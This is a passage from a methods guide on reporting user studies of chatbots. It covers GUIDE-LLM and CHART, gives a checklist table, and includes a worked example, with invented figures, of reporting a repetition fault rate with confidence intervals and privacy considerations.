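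CHART applies when researchers question a chatbot themselves and evaluate its replies. It does not cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time, for which the CHART Collaborative refers researchers to the general guidelines for those designs. CONSORT-AI, an extension of the trial guideline for AI, has existed since 2020. *Conversational Agents to Support Pain Management* found that most studies did not clearly describe the chatbot. The reviewers sometimes had to look elsewhere to learn what technology it used, a problem that CONSORT-AI might have helped with.

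The main standard of 2026 is GUIDE-LLM, which Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues introduced in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They had 80 experts vote on 22 possible items and kept the 14 that more than two-thirds supported. Researchers have to report the exact model, because "ChatGPT" can mean many models. They also have to report the date and route of access, the settings, the prompts, whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, how people checked its output, and any funding or free access from companies.

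GUIDE-LLM appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026, so it is too new for an audit of how well researchers follow it. Some studies already follow it, including *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), in which participants talked to models that played a role. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), the researchers used the form to acknowledge that they could not give the models' sizes and that the model names might later refer to different versions.

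GUIDE-LLM's only items about participants concern consent and the handling of personal data, so it covers the chatbot in a user study but not how the researchers found people or what they asked them. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) points out that neither CHART nor TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for language models in medicine, has an item for automated judges.

### A checklist for user studies

The following list combines parts of these standards with items that matter when one person talks to a chatbot many times.

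| What to report | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The model's name and version, and the dates of the conversations | Readers cannot tell which model people used, because companies change the model behind a product name. |
| The interface, the settings, and whether the chatbot had web search and memory | Another team may unknowingly test a different set-up, as the dispute over the 2026 voting test showed. |
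| How the researchers found and paid participants, and how many left | Readers may mistake the views of daily users, or of people paid to find faults, for those of users in general. |
| The number and length of conversations | A chatbot that people tried for ten minutes may seem less repetitive than one they used for a month. |
| The exact questions and answer options | Participants may have rated repeated words, repeated questions or a dull routine, and readers cannot tell which. |
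| Who labelled the faults, with what instructions and agreement | A difference between two chatbots may really be a difference between two labellers. |
| The counts behind every percentage | Readers may mistake a share of complaints for a share of users. |
| How many turns or conversations came from each person, and how the analysis allowed for this | A few talkative people may decide the result, and the confidence interval will be too narrow. |
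| Any change to the chatbot or the questions during the study, with its date | The effect of an update may look like users growing tired of the chatbot. |
| Funding, jobs and free access from companies | Readers cannot allow for the researchers' interest in a good result. |
| Transcripts, or the reason for withholding them | Nobody else can check the labels or look for a fault that the researchers did not consider. |

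Researchers cannot always fill in the second row completely, because companies rarely publish all the instructions that their websites add to a conversation. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* deals with this by evaluating the product as users see it, with its recorded settings, and making no claims about the model alone.

### One finding, reported in full

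Suppose a team writes, "Users found the chatbot repetitive." Readers can't tell whether two people mentioned it in an interview or half the participants did, or whether anyone minded. A full version, with invented details, might read:

> From 5 October to 1 November 2026, 120 adults in the UK used the chatbot Marlow on its website for their own purposes, with web search and memory switched on. The company replaced version 2.1 with version 2.2 on 19 October. Participants came from a paid research panel and received £20 each, however much they used the chatbot. They held 1,440 conversations containing 8,640 chatbot turns. Two observers independently labelled ten randomly chosen chatbot turns from each participant, five from each version. They called a turn repetitive if its main content had already come up in the same conversation and the participant had not asked for it again. Their agreement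 (Cohen's kappa) was 0.71, and a third observer settled the differences. The fault rate was 8.0% (96 of 1,200 turns; 95% confidence interval 5.6% to 10.4%). It was 8.7% with version 2.1 and 7.3% with version 2.2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The observers also read all the participants' messages and found that 12 people complained about repetition, in 15 conversations (1.0%), a complaint rate of 10% of participants (6% to 17%). Eighteen people stopped during the last week. Eleven of them replied to a message asking why, and 4 named repetition. At the end, 54 of the remaining 102 participants (53%; 43% to 62%) answered yes to "In the past week, did the chatbot repeat itself?" Those 54 were then asked, "How much did this bother you?", with answers from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a great deal). The average severity was 3.1 (2.8 to 3.4), and 17 people answered 4 or 5. The company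 provided free accounts but had no part in the analysis. Redacted transcripts from the 71 participants who agreed to share them are available with the paper.

The original sentence was defensible, since 53% of the people who finished had noticed repetition. But only 17 of the 102 were bothered enough by it to choose 4 or 5. That share is probably a little low because it leaves out the people who stopped early, some of them because of repetition.

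The interval around the fault rate allows for ten turns from one person tending to be alike. If the 1,200 turns had been independent, the interval would have run from 6.5% to 9.5%. In this example, turns from the same person have a correlation of 0.15, so the formula used earlier for turns within a conversation gives 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.15 = 2.35. This makes the interval √2.35, or about 1.5, times as wide.

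The observers labelled ten turns from each participant, so the fault rate also gives each participant equal weight. To estimate the share of all 8,640 turns that were repetitive, the team would need to give more weight to people who chatted more. The definition covers only repetition within a conversation, so a greeting that Marlow used every morning would not count, although participants might well have been thinking of it when they answered the question.

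### Objections to fuller reporting

Transcripts can contain medical details, family quarrels and other people's names. When the GUIDE-LLM experts voted on whether to require them, the proposal got 53 of 80 votes (66.2%), one short of the number it needed, so transcripts are an optional item. CHART requires all the chatbot's replies, but there the researchers write the questions themselves, so there is no user's privacy to protect.

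Researchers can partly protect participants' privacy by redacting the transcripts they publish. If they replace each name or place with the same code every time, for example "Person A", readers can still see the chatbot repeating itself. Researchers have to redact the chatbot's replies too, since chatbots often restate what a user has told them. People who share their chats may differ from those who refuse, so researchers should compare the two groups' ratings. If they cannot publish any transcripts, they can have an outside researcher label a sample under a confidentiality agreement and report how often those labels match their own.

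The model used in a study may be gone by the time the paper appears. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that companies do not have to disclose changes to commercial models and can withdraw access without notice. Researchers can reduce the problem by using a dated version, if the company offers one, or a model whose weights they can download and keep. Another team can then repeat the study with the same model, but it may no longer resemble the product people use.

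Repeating the study in waves shows how the product changes, and including the same frozen model in every wave makes the results easier to interpret. For example, people might rate a company's current chatbot 3.8 out of 5 in the spring and 3.8 again in the autumn, after an update. If similar people rated the frozen model 3.8 in the spring but 3.4 in the autumn, users have probably become harder to please, and the current chatbot has improved enough to keep up. The developers of the scripted chatbot MYLO suspected such a rise in expectations but had no frozen model to test this with. The method does not suit questions about current events, because the frozen model's knowledge gets older between waves, which would also lower its ratings.

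Small teams may also lack time for long checklists. Feuerriegel and colleagues cut theirs from 29 possible items to 14, partly because experts wanted a short list. Mei and colleagues concede that teams working on fast-changing models may reasonably put speed first, but argue that a single paragraph can hold most of the essentials. Their example paragraph, about their own audit, gives the labellers' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, with a kappa of 0.54, whereas their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. Such slips are easy to make when summarising a study afterwards, which is a good reason to fill in the checklist during the study.

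The model's version takes a minute to note on the day of the study and may be impossible to find out a year later. Small studies have less to report. A team that interviews 12 people once each doesn't need to correct for repeated conversations, but it still has to report the questions it asked and how many of the 12 mentioned repetition.
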